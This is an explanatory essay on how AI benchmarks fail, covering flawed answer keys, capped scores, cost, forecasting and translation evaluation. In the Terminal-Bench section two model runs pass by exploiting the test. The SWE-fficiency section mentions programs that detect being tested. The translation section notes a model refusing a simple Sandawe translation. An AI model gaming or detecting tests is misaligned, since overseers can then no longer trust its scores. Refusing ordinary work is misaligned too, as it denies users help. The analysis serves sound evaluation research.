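OpenAI found flawed tests when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. A system receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether it has succeeded. In 2024 OpenAI had paid engineers to screen the tasks for fairness. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).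 About a third of the 138 had tests that were too narrow and rejected working solutions because of details such as the name of a function. In one case, a solution could pass only if it included a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned. Nearly a fifth had tests for features that the description hadn't asked for.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, where we should expect more flawed tasks. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the whole benchmark. Some models still passed tests like these, and OpenAI found signs that leading models had seen some of the tasks and solutions during training. A model that picks exactly the right name when the task never mentions it has probably seen it before, so passing a flawed task can be more suspicious than failing it.

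Humanity's Last Exam was exposed to the same problem from the start, because its organisers kept only questions that leading models got wrong. Even a simple question with a wrong answer key easily passes that filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 3% of the roughly 70,000 attempted questions had wrong keys. If all 2,100 got through, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that passed. Only the human reviewers could have removed them, and they didn't have to verify a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

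In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, used an AI agent to check the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research, and had experts examine a sample. It estimated that about 29% of the answers directly conflicted with the research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson, an element of which scientists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid and is too reactive to count as noble. The exam's organisers arranged their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The gap between the two figures suggests that experts can disagree about what makes an answer wrong, as well as about particular answers.

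Checking the items that strong models fail is an efficient way to find mistakes, but if auditors look only at failures, every correction either raises a score or leaves it unchanged. They never find wrong answer keys that match the models' answers, perhaps because the models learned the same misconception from the same textbooks as the question's author. A fairer audit would also include a random sample of items that every model passed.

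### Answers that nobody can check in time

Suppose a company's board asks an AI system whether to buy a competitor, and the system advises against it. If the board follows the advice, it will never find out how the purchase would have gone. If it ignores the advice and the purchase fails, the failure may be due to bad luck. Researchers can score weather forecasts by collecting thousands of them, but a large company makes few such decisions, and each may take ten years to show results.

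A long legal judgment is easier to check in parts. A clerk can confirm that the cases it cites exist, that the quotations are accurate and that the damages add up. These checks don't show whether the judgment gave the right weight to two conflicting precedents. A higher court can overturn the decision, but that shows that more senior judges disagreed with it, not that it was wrong.

Checking an answer is hardest when a system reaches a conclusion the experts didn't expect. The system may have found something they missed, or made a subtle mistake and defended it well. Either way, the experts see a fluent argument and accurate sources. If they mark down whatever they can't follow, the better system loses marks, as a perfect chess program would have if grandmasters had graded its moves. Giving credit for whatever they can't refute rewards skill at persuasion instead. Asking the system to explain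 itself helps only to the extent that the explanation breaks down into pieces the experts can check.

Ignaz Semmelweis faced experts of this kind in 1847, when he had the doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution. He couldn't properly explain why it worked, because germ theory didn't exist yet, and many leading doctors rejected his conclusions. A panel of those doctors would probably have failed his advice if they had graded it on its reasoning. His evidence was that deaths in the ward fell sharply within months. He could show this because the ward admitted hundreds of women every month and recorded how many died, whereas a board deciding whether to buy a competitor has only one case and no comparable record.

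## Scores capped at a human reference, and scores with room above it

Semmelweis measured the death rate in his ward, which could still show improvement after it had dropped below that of every other hospital. If an inspector had recorded only whether each ward's death rate was below average, a ward just below average and a ward with no deaths would have received the same mark.

Many AI benchmarks work like the inspector's record, so it helps to ask whether a system with full marks could still do better at the task. On MMLU's question about the list of numbers, a system that answers 76 can't do better, since no answer can be more correct. A program that takes 50 seconds can still get faster, but if a benchmark gives full marks to anything under a minute, the score won't show the improvement. An open-ended score records the measured quantity itself, such as running time, which can keep improving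 past the best human result.

### Forty contests with no perfect answer

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turns 40 programming contests held by the Japanese company AtCoder into a benchmark. In one of them, contestants write a program that picks 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and plans a driver's route, which must start and end at the office and visit each order's restaurant before its customer. A route of length T scores 100,000,000 / (1,000 + T), so shortening it from 5,000 to 4,500 raises the score from 16,667 to 18,182. This formula can score a route even though nobody knows the shortest possible one.

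Epoch AI recommends optimisation problems like these as successors to the older reasoning tests. Its other examples are AlgoTune, where systems speed up numerical programs, and PostTrainBench, where they train an existing AI model further. These tests can have a human baseline and still leave room for higher scores after a system reaches it.

This advantage is easy to lose when recording the results. A database described on Stanford AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench* page reduces each ALE-Bench result to whether the judging system accepted the program. Two models score a perfect 1 by that measure and others score 0.995, but an accepted program may still plan a terrible route.

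Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, measured how much information a pass mark loses. They took published ALE-Bench results for 145 models and sorted the best ten into tiers, starting a new tier when a model was significantly worse than the leader of the current one. The top ten formed three tiers when scored by contest performance, the benchmark's official measure. They then gave each model a pass on every problem where it matched the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten merged into one tier. Nearly half of all the runs had beaten the median contestant, but a pass doesn't show by how much.

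The usual remedy for saturation is a harder test, so Dong and colleagues raised the pass mark to the level of the contest winner. This split the top ten of the newer models into two tiers. But 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 now scored zero on every problem, as did 73% of the newer ones. A pass mark chosen to separate the older models put the newer top ten back into one tier. Each pass mark could distinguish models only within a narrow band of ability, and moving the mark just moved the band. (A real successor to a benchmark would usually have new tasks too, which this experiment doesn't cover.)

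An open-ended score separated the newer top ten models into three tiers and the older top ten into two. No model scored zero on everything. With only 40 problems, the evidence is firm for at least two tiers among the newer models and weaker for a third.

A score with room above the human reference helps mainly where many systems have already reached that reference. On AlgoTune, 71% of runs beat the reference, and the open-ended score separated systems into three tiers, compared with two under the capped score. On METR's tasks, fewer than 4% of runs beat the human baseline, so removing the cap could make little difference. On MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions, counting medals separated the top ten better than the open-ended score did, because a few extreme results made its averages noisy.

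An open-ended score cannot fix unreliable marking either. On SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI audited, the top ten agents solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks and formed a single tier. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, while neighbours in the ranking were typically 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points apart. Correcting the results reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose scores differed, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. The order of neighbouring agents was therefore mostly noise, which better tests and more tasks would reduce but a higher ceiling would not.

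### Three models that all passed

Some tests measure a useful quantity and then discard it. Terminal-Bench tests agents that work through a computer's command line, and one of its tasks is to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query, compares the time with a threshold and reports only a pass or a fail. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks work like this. They changed the tests for 13 of them to print the measured number, which took a line or two of code per task, and ran four models three times on each. The experiment cost about $115.

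Under pass/fail scoring, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied, and only GPT-5.3 Codex scored differently. On the portfolio-optimization task, every run by the three tied models passed, but the median speedup was 10.9 times for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3 times for the other two. The reference solution's speedup was also about 1.3 times. On another task, the three models' median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60. Of all the passing runs, 69% beat the reference solution.

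The differences on single tasks are large, but they don't yet support a ranking. Across all 13 tasks, the measured quantities separated only one of the three tied pairs. That separation was borderline and disappeared when the researchers looked only at passing runs.

### Turning seconds into a score

A benchmark can't sensibly average seconds with route lengths, so it needs a common scale. Dong and colleagues derive one from two requirements. Changing the unit, say from seconds to minutes, should not change the score, so the score can depend only on x, the ratio of the system's result to a baseline. Successive improvements should also add up, so that halving a running time twice earns twice as much as halving it once. In symbols,

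f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)

The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm, f(x) = k log x. Choosing k so that the human expert scores 1 gives

score = log(system's result / baseline) / log(expert's result / baseline)

A solution scores 0 if it fails the correctness tests or is no better than the baseline. The researchers cap the score for each task at 3.

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, an expert cuts it to 50, and an AI system cuts it to 25. The system's score is log(0.25) / log(0.5) = 2, because the system halved the time twice and the expert halved it once. The table compares this with other ways of scoring the same program. The linear scores give 0 to the original program and 1 to the expert's, and continue in equal steps.

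| Running time | Pass mark at the expert's time | Linear score from time | Linear score from speed | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 s | 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 50 s (expert) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 s | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 12.5 s | 1 | 1.75 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 s | 1 | 1.9 | 19 | 3 |

The linear score based on time cannot exceed 2, the score of a program that took no time. The linear score based on speed has no upper limit, but a few very high results can dominate its average. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks accounted for 79% of the linear score and only 11% of the log-ratio score.

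*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler ratio. In each of its 498 tasks, a system must speed up widely used software, such as the Python libraries NumPy and pandas. The score is the system's speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert made a program five times as fast and the system makes it 1.2 times as fast, the system scores 0.24. The researchers chose a ratio over a percentage of tasks solved so that the benchmark would stay useful after systems overtake the experts. The best of the 15 models they tested, Claude 4.5 Opus, scored 0.225.

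The way a benchmark combines its task scores can cancel out the room above the expert. SWE-fficiency uses the harmonic mean, which gives low values heavy weight. A system that doubles the expert's speedup on nine tasks but breaks the program on a tenth, where the expert had made it 100 times faster, would score about 0.10 overall. When Dong and colleagues examined seven models on this benchmark, 36% of the runs beat the expert, yet the official score put all seven models in one tier. Scoring each run as pass or fail at the expert's level separated them into four tiers.

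The log-ratio needs its upper limit because some experts barely improve on the baseline. On one SWE-fficiency task, the expert's program was only 1.001 times as fast as the original, so a system that made the original 10% faster would score about 95 without a limit. But if the expert doubled a program's speed, the limit gives the same score of 3 to every system that makes it at least eight times as fast. When scores often reach the limit, Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the reference is too weak and should be replaced, as happened on four of their Terminal-Bench tasks. They would fix and date each baseline and reference, then link a new version of a benchmark to the old one by running a few of the same agents on both.

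### Cost as a separate measure

A better result may also reflect a bigger budget. Imajuku and colleagues tested several versions of an agent built on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The basic version had an average contest performance of 1,167 and cost about $8 per problem. A version with expert advice in its instructions and a much wider search reached 1,879 and cost about $100 per problem. It generated around 1,000 programs, more than any human contestant could try.

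Systems with the same score can also differ in cost. Six of the tied top ten agents on Terminal-Bench logged their token use, and Dong and colleagues found a sevenfold difference in the median number of tokens per run. For the four agents they could price, the median cost ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. The cheapest agent used the model with the highest price per token, so comparing token prices alone would have been misleading.

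Dong and colleagues advise against blending cost and quality into one number, because someone would have to decide how much quality a dollar is worth. When they tried it on ALE-Bench, changing that exchange rate from 0.5 to 2 reversed 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs. Among the newer models, the blended ranking tended to run opposite to the human contest ratings. Reporting cost and quality separately lets users with different priorities, such as a hospital and a hobbyist, make different choices from the same results.

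### Accidents, diagnoses and test tubes

Real-world events can also provide an open-ended score. An examiner records what a system did, waits for the outcome and compares the two, without having to judge the system's method.

Manheim considers self-driving cars superhumanly safe already, because they get into fewer accidents. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, supports this for Waymo's robotaxis. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study counted crashes that a person would typically report to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Results ranged from 76%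 fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, though a small sample in Austin showed 4% more.

Comparing two self-driving systems with each other is much harder. At Waymo's rate, 50 million miles produce only about 64 crashes. To show that a rival was 10% safer, with a gap of twice the standard error, each company would have to drive roughly 600 million miles. The required mileage grows as the cars get safer, because there are fewer crashes to count. Other companies also don't have to disclose their driverless mileage, so outsiders often can't calculate a crash rate.

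Manheim doubts that we could distinguish cars that avoid accidents caused by human drivers from cars that don't. The Waymo study counts crashes regardless of fault, so enough miles could reveal the difference. Manheim's other example is whether self-driving cars would still be safer than people at much higher speeds. More miles can't show this, because the cars keep to the speed limit and outcomes provide evidence only about what people allow a system to do.

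For Manheim's cancer scans, the relevant outcome is a later diagnosis. Suppose doctors find cancer on 8 of 1,000 scans, and an AI system flags the same 8 patients and 4 more. Scored against the doctors' readings, the system has 4 false alarms. Two years later, doctors diagnose cancer in 3 of those 4 patients. The examiner can now count 11 correct detections and 1 false alarm for the system, and 3 missed cancers for the doctors.

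Manheim thinks such a follow-up is unlikely. Someone would have to store the original readings and examine all 1,000 patients with equal care. If doctors know whom the system flagged, they may find more cancers among those patients simply because they examine them more often. A later diagnosis is also an imperfect measure of benefit, since some slow-growing tumours would never have harmed the patient.

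Laboratories can often get an answer faster. If an AI system designs a protein to attach to part of a virus, chemists can make the protein and measure the concentration at which it occupies half of the binding sites. A lower concentration means tighter binding. The chemists don't need to know why the design works, and the protein can bind more tightly than any that people have designed. However, the test measures only binding, and a protein that binds tightly in a test tube may be useless as a medicine.

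### Forecasting against the best people

ForecastBench collects probability forecasts of future events and scores them once the outcomes are known. Its questions come from data series such as share prices, and from prediction markets and similar platforms. It uses superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, as the human comparison. The benchmark uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

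The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* describes an earlier round in which people led the best language models by 0.017 points. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, doesn't consider it saturated, because the human median is a reference point that systems can pass.

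The comparison with people is weaker than the scoring of the models. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from those the latest models answered, so the institute has to use a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work together and update often, and are more accurate when they do. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. *Not So Fast* also points out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A model can score well by copying prices that other forecasters produced.

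The forecasting platform Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. As on ForecastBench, the best systems are now about level with the best people as a group, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

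Confirming a small lead over that level would take a long time. For events with a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 75% has 0.2125. The gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 1,300 independent questions.

Questions about what would happen if somebody took an action are even harder to score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how cutting police funding would affect crime. As with the board's decision about buying a competitor, nobody sees what happens under both choices. When the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Their success at ordinary forecasting doesn't show that they have caught up on conditional questions.

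### Where a measured quantity misleads

A system can improve a number without doing what people wanted. SWE-fficiency's scoring software rejects programs that reuse an answer saved from the first timing run or try to detect whether they are being tested. In the Terminal-Bench experiment, Dong and colleagues found two GPT-5.3 Codex runs that had passed by exploiting the test. The printed quantities for both runs looked unusual, so keeping the number helped expose the cheating.

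Legitimate improvements can also have drawbacks that the score doesn't measure. Ma and colleagues found that models preferred small changes tailored to the particular input, while experts made deeper changes that were easier to maintain. Timing alone doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of change. The examiner could add tests of memory use and readability, but would then have to decide how to weigh each against speed.

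The best possible result may also lie just above the human one. In December 2025 an agent from Sakana AI, the company that developed ALE-Bench with AtCoder, won a four-hour contest against 804 people, using a method that the problem's author hadn't anticipated. But on Wizwand's *Scheduling on AtCoder Heuristic Contest ahc058 (official leaderboard)*, its score of 848,373,282 is only 0.08% above the best human's. A later system beat the agent's score by 0.005%. Without knowing the optimum, nobody can tell whether these small margins mean that everyone is close to it or that everyone has missed a much better approach.

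ALE-Bench's official performance measure would not show even these differences, because it depends only on a system's rank among the human contestants. It reaches its maximum at first place, however large the winning margin. Imajuku and colleagues note that researchers could compare AI systems by raw score instead.

Many tasks have no measured quantity that could be kept as a score. Dong and colleagues looked through 80 tasks from three other benchmarks, which cover software repairs, computer use and customer service, and found none whose test compared a quantity with a threshold. They suggest stating a hard requirement and a direction of preference, as in a metal bracket that must carry a given load and should be as light as possible. This works well for brackets, but it is much harder to name a quantity to maximize in a legal judgment or a translation. Translation researchers have long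 relied on comparison with a version written by a person.

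## Translation: when the human version is no longer the best

Suppose a human translator and two AI systems translate two German sentences: "Frau Keller kam um halb drei an. Ihr Zug hatte Verspätung." The phrase "halb drei" looks like "half three" but means 2:30, and the human translator forgets this.

| Version | Translation | Words shared with the reference | Penalty for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
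| Human reference | Ms Keller arrived at half past three. Her train was late. | 11 of 11 | 5 |
| System A | Ms Keller arrived at half past three. Her train was delayed. | 10 of 11 | 5 |
| System B | Ms Keller got there at 2:30. Her train had been delayed. | 5 of 11 | 0 |

Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, score a translation by how many short runs of words or characters it shares with a human reference. Counting single shared words roughly approximates this, and gives 10 to System A, which repeats the translator's mistake, and 5 to System B, which gets the time right. Correcting the reference to "half past two" barely helps, because System A would still share nine words with it and System B only five. There are many good ways to translate the passage, and these metrics penalise those that differ from the reference.

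Newer metrics, such as xCOMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained to predict the scores people would give. They can treat "got there" as equivalent to "arrived". Some versions compare the translation with a reference, while others use only the source text and the translation.

People can also mark the translation directly. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an expert highlights each error, assigns it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and calls it major or minor. A major error usually adds five penalty points and a minor error adds one. System A and the human reference each get five points for the wrong time, while System B gets none. MQM can therefore show that a system has beaten the translator, which is impossible when translations are scored by their overlap with the reference, because the reference always matches itself best. A cheaper scheme, Error Span Annotation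 (ESA), drops the categories and asks the annotator for a final score from 0 to 100.

Many researchers rely on automatic metrics alone. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) reviewed 82 papers from 2025 on translation models and found that 55 reported no human evaluation.

### The dispute of 2018

Microsoft researchers claimed in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) that their system had matched professional translators. They defined parity as finding no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave the human and machine translations. By this definition, parity is easier to reach when the test is small or the judges are careless, because both make a real difference harder to detect.

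Two replies examined how the translations had been judged. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) investigated whether evaluators had missed differences because they saw sentences without the rest of the document. A sentence can read well alone and still use the wrong pronoun for someone introduced a paragraph earlier. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) also questioned the evaluators' translation skills and asked which language the source texts were originally written in.

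Similar claims followed the 2019 contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual comparison of systems. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) repeated the evaluation with changes to address the lack of context, the evaluators' limited proficiency and the use of a reference translation. The claims covered three translation directions, and the new results supported only the claim of parity from English to German.

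### Where the human reference ranks now

WMT's annotators mark errors in the human reference translation as well as in the systems' output, so the reference is ranked alongside the systems. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected these rankings from the contests that used MQM. The reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. In English to German, the only pair that appears in all three years, a human reference came first in 2022 and 2023, but the better of two references came sixth out of 19 in 2024. The texts and annotators also changed from year to year, so better systems may not explain the whole fall.

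Between 19% and 87% of the segments in the human reference contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. A segment is the text that annotators judge at one time, often a sentence or paragraph. A reference with errors in most of its segments can still be better than the machine translations. The 2022 English-to-Chinese reference came first despite errors in 86% of its segments. That pair's annotations came from three passes rather than one, which probably raised the count.

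Kim and colleagues also tested how a faulty reference affects automatic metrics. They scored the same machine translation against a clean reference and against one they had damaged in one of seven ways, such as adding typos or swapping people's names. A metric failed on a segment if the damaged reference produced the higher score. The best metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, rarely failed on most kinds of damage, but with swapped names xCOMET failed on 27% of segments and MetricX on 23%, while chrF failed on 98%. Kim and colleagues write that no metric detects a swapped name, which is too strong for the best two. When they ranked nine translation systems, the name swaps reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs under chrF and up to 3 under the best two metrics.

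The chrF result looks odd because a wrong name in the reference should reduce its overlap with the translation, but scores rose by 43 points on average, and rose most where the fewest names had changed. The references had probably changed in some other way too. GPT-5.5 wrote them, whereas simple rules produced most of the other damaged references, so the model may have reworded the sentences in ways that brought them closer to machine output. Some of the reversals could then come from the rewording rather than the names.

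Checking naturally occurring errors instead of planted ones avoids this problem. For 288 English-to-German segments, WMT had a human translation with no marked errors and a second human reference. Kim and colleagues used chrF to score the error-free translations against the second reference. The average score was 59.9 when that reference was also error-free and 52.2 when it wasn't. Part of this gap probably reflects harder segments, because a metric that doesn't use the reference also gave lower scores to the translations paired with flawed references. Still, all of those translations were free of marked errors, and a metric that depends on overlap can't detect that the reference is at fault.

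### More accurate but less fluent

A single ranking can hide the different strengths of human and machine translations. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators judge English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 contest, scoring accuracy and fluency separately from 1 to 100. The human reference scored 80.8 for accuracy, behind the systems Dubformer (83.7) and Claude 3.5 (82.4). But it led on fluency with 87.1, against 84.1 for Dubformer and 78.8 for Claude 3.5. When the researchers added up the severity of every error, the three were statistically tied.

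Which version is better therefore depends on the reader. Someone following a safety procedure will care most about accuracy, while someone reading a novel may accept a slight change in meaning for more natural Russian. The result is evidence that the more accurate translation can be the less natural one, but these systems are now two years old, so it is weaker evidence of how large the gap is today.

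WMT's organisers responded to rising scores by looking for harder texts. The report on the 2025 contest, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". The 2026 test includes transcripts of videos, social media posts with screenshots, and text from software menus. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes an older test, WMT24++, as mostly "solved" and significantly easier than the 2026 test.

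*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the harder test's results for 44 systems from the annotations that WMT released. This time, human translation from scratch came first. Human post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine translation, came eighth when every segment counted equally and second when every document did. The choice of weighting matters because a spoken document is a single segment, while a software document can contain dozens.

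These rankings aren't a fair comparison, because the human translations cover only six of the 16 language pairs. They do suggest that people may still lead mainly where a translator benefits from seeing or hearing what is going on. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on documents that were only text and 74.7 on those with video or screenshots, while human translation from scratch averaged about 83 on both speech and other documents.

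### Judges who disagree by more than the systems differ

All these rankings depend on the people who mark the errors. Popov and colleagues compared three groups of judges on the same eight English-to-Russian translations, one of which was human. The original WMT annotators and an in-house group both used ESA. The in-house judges were native Russian speakers with advanced English but didn't need translation experience.

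| Judges | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Human translation's place by overall score | Human translation's place by error penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 3rd | 1st |
| In-house group | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 3rd | 4th |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1st | 3rd |

The in-house group found five times as many errors as the WMT annotators under the same scheme, so the choice of judges and the time they spend can matter more than the instructions. In the overall scores from WMT's annotators, the human translation was statistically tied with six systems, so all six had reached parity by Microsoft's 2018 definition. The professional translators' scores separated most of those systems from the human version and from one another.

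Software can already do better than the hurried WMT annotators by one measure. An automatic annotator built on GPT-4o marked 44% of the errors that the professional translators found, compared with 21% for the WMT annotators and 52% for the in-house group. But marking more text raises this score, and a program that highlighted every word would catch every error. The comparison is strong evidence against treating quick human annotation as the truth, but weaker evidence that the program is better at judging translations than the annotators are.

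Professional translators also miss errors when they follow the full MQM scheme. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked them to review their own annotations. The translators deleted about a tenth of the errors they had marked, and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. Before this review, two annotators agreed on which of two translations was better, or that they tied, about 53% of the time for Chinese to English and 57% for English to German. After both sets of annotations were reviewed, agreement rose to about 57% and 65%.

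Asking people to review existing error marks has its own risk, because they may accept marks that are wrong. Riley and colleagues tested this by adding false error marks to some documents. Annotators left 13% of the false marks unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other, and one annotator left 79% unchanged.

Inconsistent marking can also favour one system over another, because one could lose points for a mistake that goes unmarked in the other. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, looked at mistakes that appeared in two systems' translations of the same text. Annotators who saw one translation at a time marked the same words in both only 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. Showing the two translations side by side raised the figures to 68% and 79%. WMT (2026) planned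 to have annotators compare translations this way in its 2026 contest.

If disagreements are random, more judgements will average them out, but the number needed grows quickly as systems become more alike. Suppose one system is truly one point better on a 100-point scale, and the gap an annotator reports on a single segment is typically about 20 points off. The average gap then reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,600 segments. At the professional translators' pace of 6.3 minutes per translation, comparing two systems in one language pair would take roughly 340 hours.

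Extra judgements don't help with an error that every annotator overlooks, or with a real disagreement about what makes a translation good. If some annotators care most about natural Russian and others about exact meaning, the winner may depend on how many of each the organisers hired. A "gold standard" in translation is the average opinion of a particular group of people who had a particular amount of time. It is still useful for comparing systems that differ a lot, but when systems are close, different judges may rank them differently.

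### Scoring without a reference

If human references contain errors, researchers can instead use metrics that score a translation against the source text alone. Kanojia and colleagues tried to use such metrics to build substitute references for the 2026 contest. They had seven AI models translate 3,277 documents, scored the translations with three of these metrics, and picked the highest-scoring version of each document.

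A language-identification program flagged 154 of the chosen translations as in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms in which the program mistook Indonesian for Malay. Most of the others were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian when the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. None of the three metrics detected the mistake, which a speaker of the requested language would notice at once. The researchers fixed it by subtracting points when the program detected the wrong language.

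Human scores, released later, differed sharply from those of MetricX, the metric used to make the final selection. MetricX rated the translation model TranslateGemma best of the seven models, ahead of GPT-5.5. Human annotators gave the selected TranslateGemma translations an average of 54 out of 100 and the GPT-5.5 ones 79. Across all seven models, the metric's ranking had almost no relation to the human one (a rank correlation of 0.07). Kanojia and colleagues had warned that developers may tune translation systems on the same family of metrics later used to evaluate them. Such tuning can raise a system's scores without improving its translations.

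General-purpose AI models can also judge translations. *North Small Translate* uses GPT-5.6 Sol because older metrics no longer agree well with people. But an AI judge can be biased toward certain kinds of translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes one that gave human post-editing an average rank of 1.3 and human translation from scratch an average rank of 13.3. The paper suggests that the judge may reward polish, or that it may prefer translations that stay close to the structure of the source and mark down the freer choices of someone translating from scratch. The second explanation is more likely because the human annotators ranked translation from scratch first. If it is correct, this judge would also mark down a future system that learned to translate as freely as a good human does.

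### Writing a rule for each mistake

For the Last Translation Benchmark (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), contributors look for a short text that AI systems mistranslate, then write a rule that describes the mistake. This means annotators don't have to judge a whole translation. One example is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The leading models translated "nurses" into Czech as "sestry", which means female nurses, although the nurses must be men to hold that record. The rule forbids that word and others that imply the nurses are women.

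A contributor also supplies a correct translation. The project's website then runs up to ten translation models and has an AI model check each result against the rules. An example is eligible only if the human translation passes and all but two of the models fail. Another contributor who knows both languages then reviews the example and checks that an expert could reasonably have translated it correctly. The first version has 3,456 examples in 109 languages.

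The rule makes checking much easier than translating. A checker who would never have thought about the nurses' sex can look for "sestry" and point to it. The word is then an error witness, which is a short, checkable piece of evidence that a specific part of an answer is wrong. Without rules, AI judges gave the models high marks, and many ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's translations above the human ones. Rules also made the judges favour their own translations less.

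When the open model Gemma 4 checked translations of 911 selected text-only examples, the human translations passed 99% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 34%. No other model passed more than 21%. These figures don't measure how far people are ahead in general, because the human translators wrote the rules used to check their own translations, and the models' scores are low partly by design, as on Humanity's Last Exam. But 19 models that the contributors never saw also scored low, so the examples don't just reflect quirks of the models on the website.

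One experiment gave the models the rules before they translated, and their average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. When they had to write their own rules first, it reached only 13%. The models could usually translate acceptably once told what to watch for, but they rarely noticed the difficulty themselves.

People had the same problem to a lesser degree. Zouhar and colleagues asked 22 fluent speakers to score translations of 317 examples. Without the rules, the speakers gave the human translations 81 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77. With the rules, they gave 91 and 68. Some of this change may have come about because the rules reflected what the contributors thought was important, and the speakers didn't always agree. But many speakers had probably missed real mistakes that they noticed only after reading the rules.

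So contributors can keep adding harder examples to the benchmark, but only for mistakes that at least one person can recognise. They already needed about ten attempts on average to find a valid example, and this number will probably rise as models improve. Language models haven't helped much, because reviewers usually rejected model-written rules and examples as too generic. The score is also capped at 100%, which leaves no room to reward more graceful prose.

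### Poems, jokes and languages with little text

Translating many of the benchmark's examples takes more than matching words correctly. A Thai joke about a short, fat elephant, for example, depends on a change in how a word sounds. The contributor's English version ends with "elefat", while Gemma 4 wrote "Elephant? Chunky!" Every model also garbled a passage of classical Telugu poetry when translating it into modern Telugu, partly because of a sound that is now rare. These are good examples of what people can still do better, but they were selected because models failed on them, so they can't show how often people would translate ordinary novels or poems better than models.

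Translation fails in more basic ways for languages with little written material. Asked to translate "What's your name?" from Sandawe, a language of Tanzania, into Arabic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a question about whether someone had seen the rabbit. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to try. Both are older models, but speakers of common European languages rarely see this kind of mistake any more.

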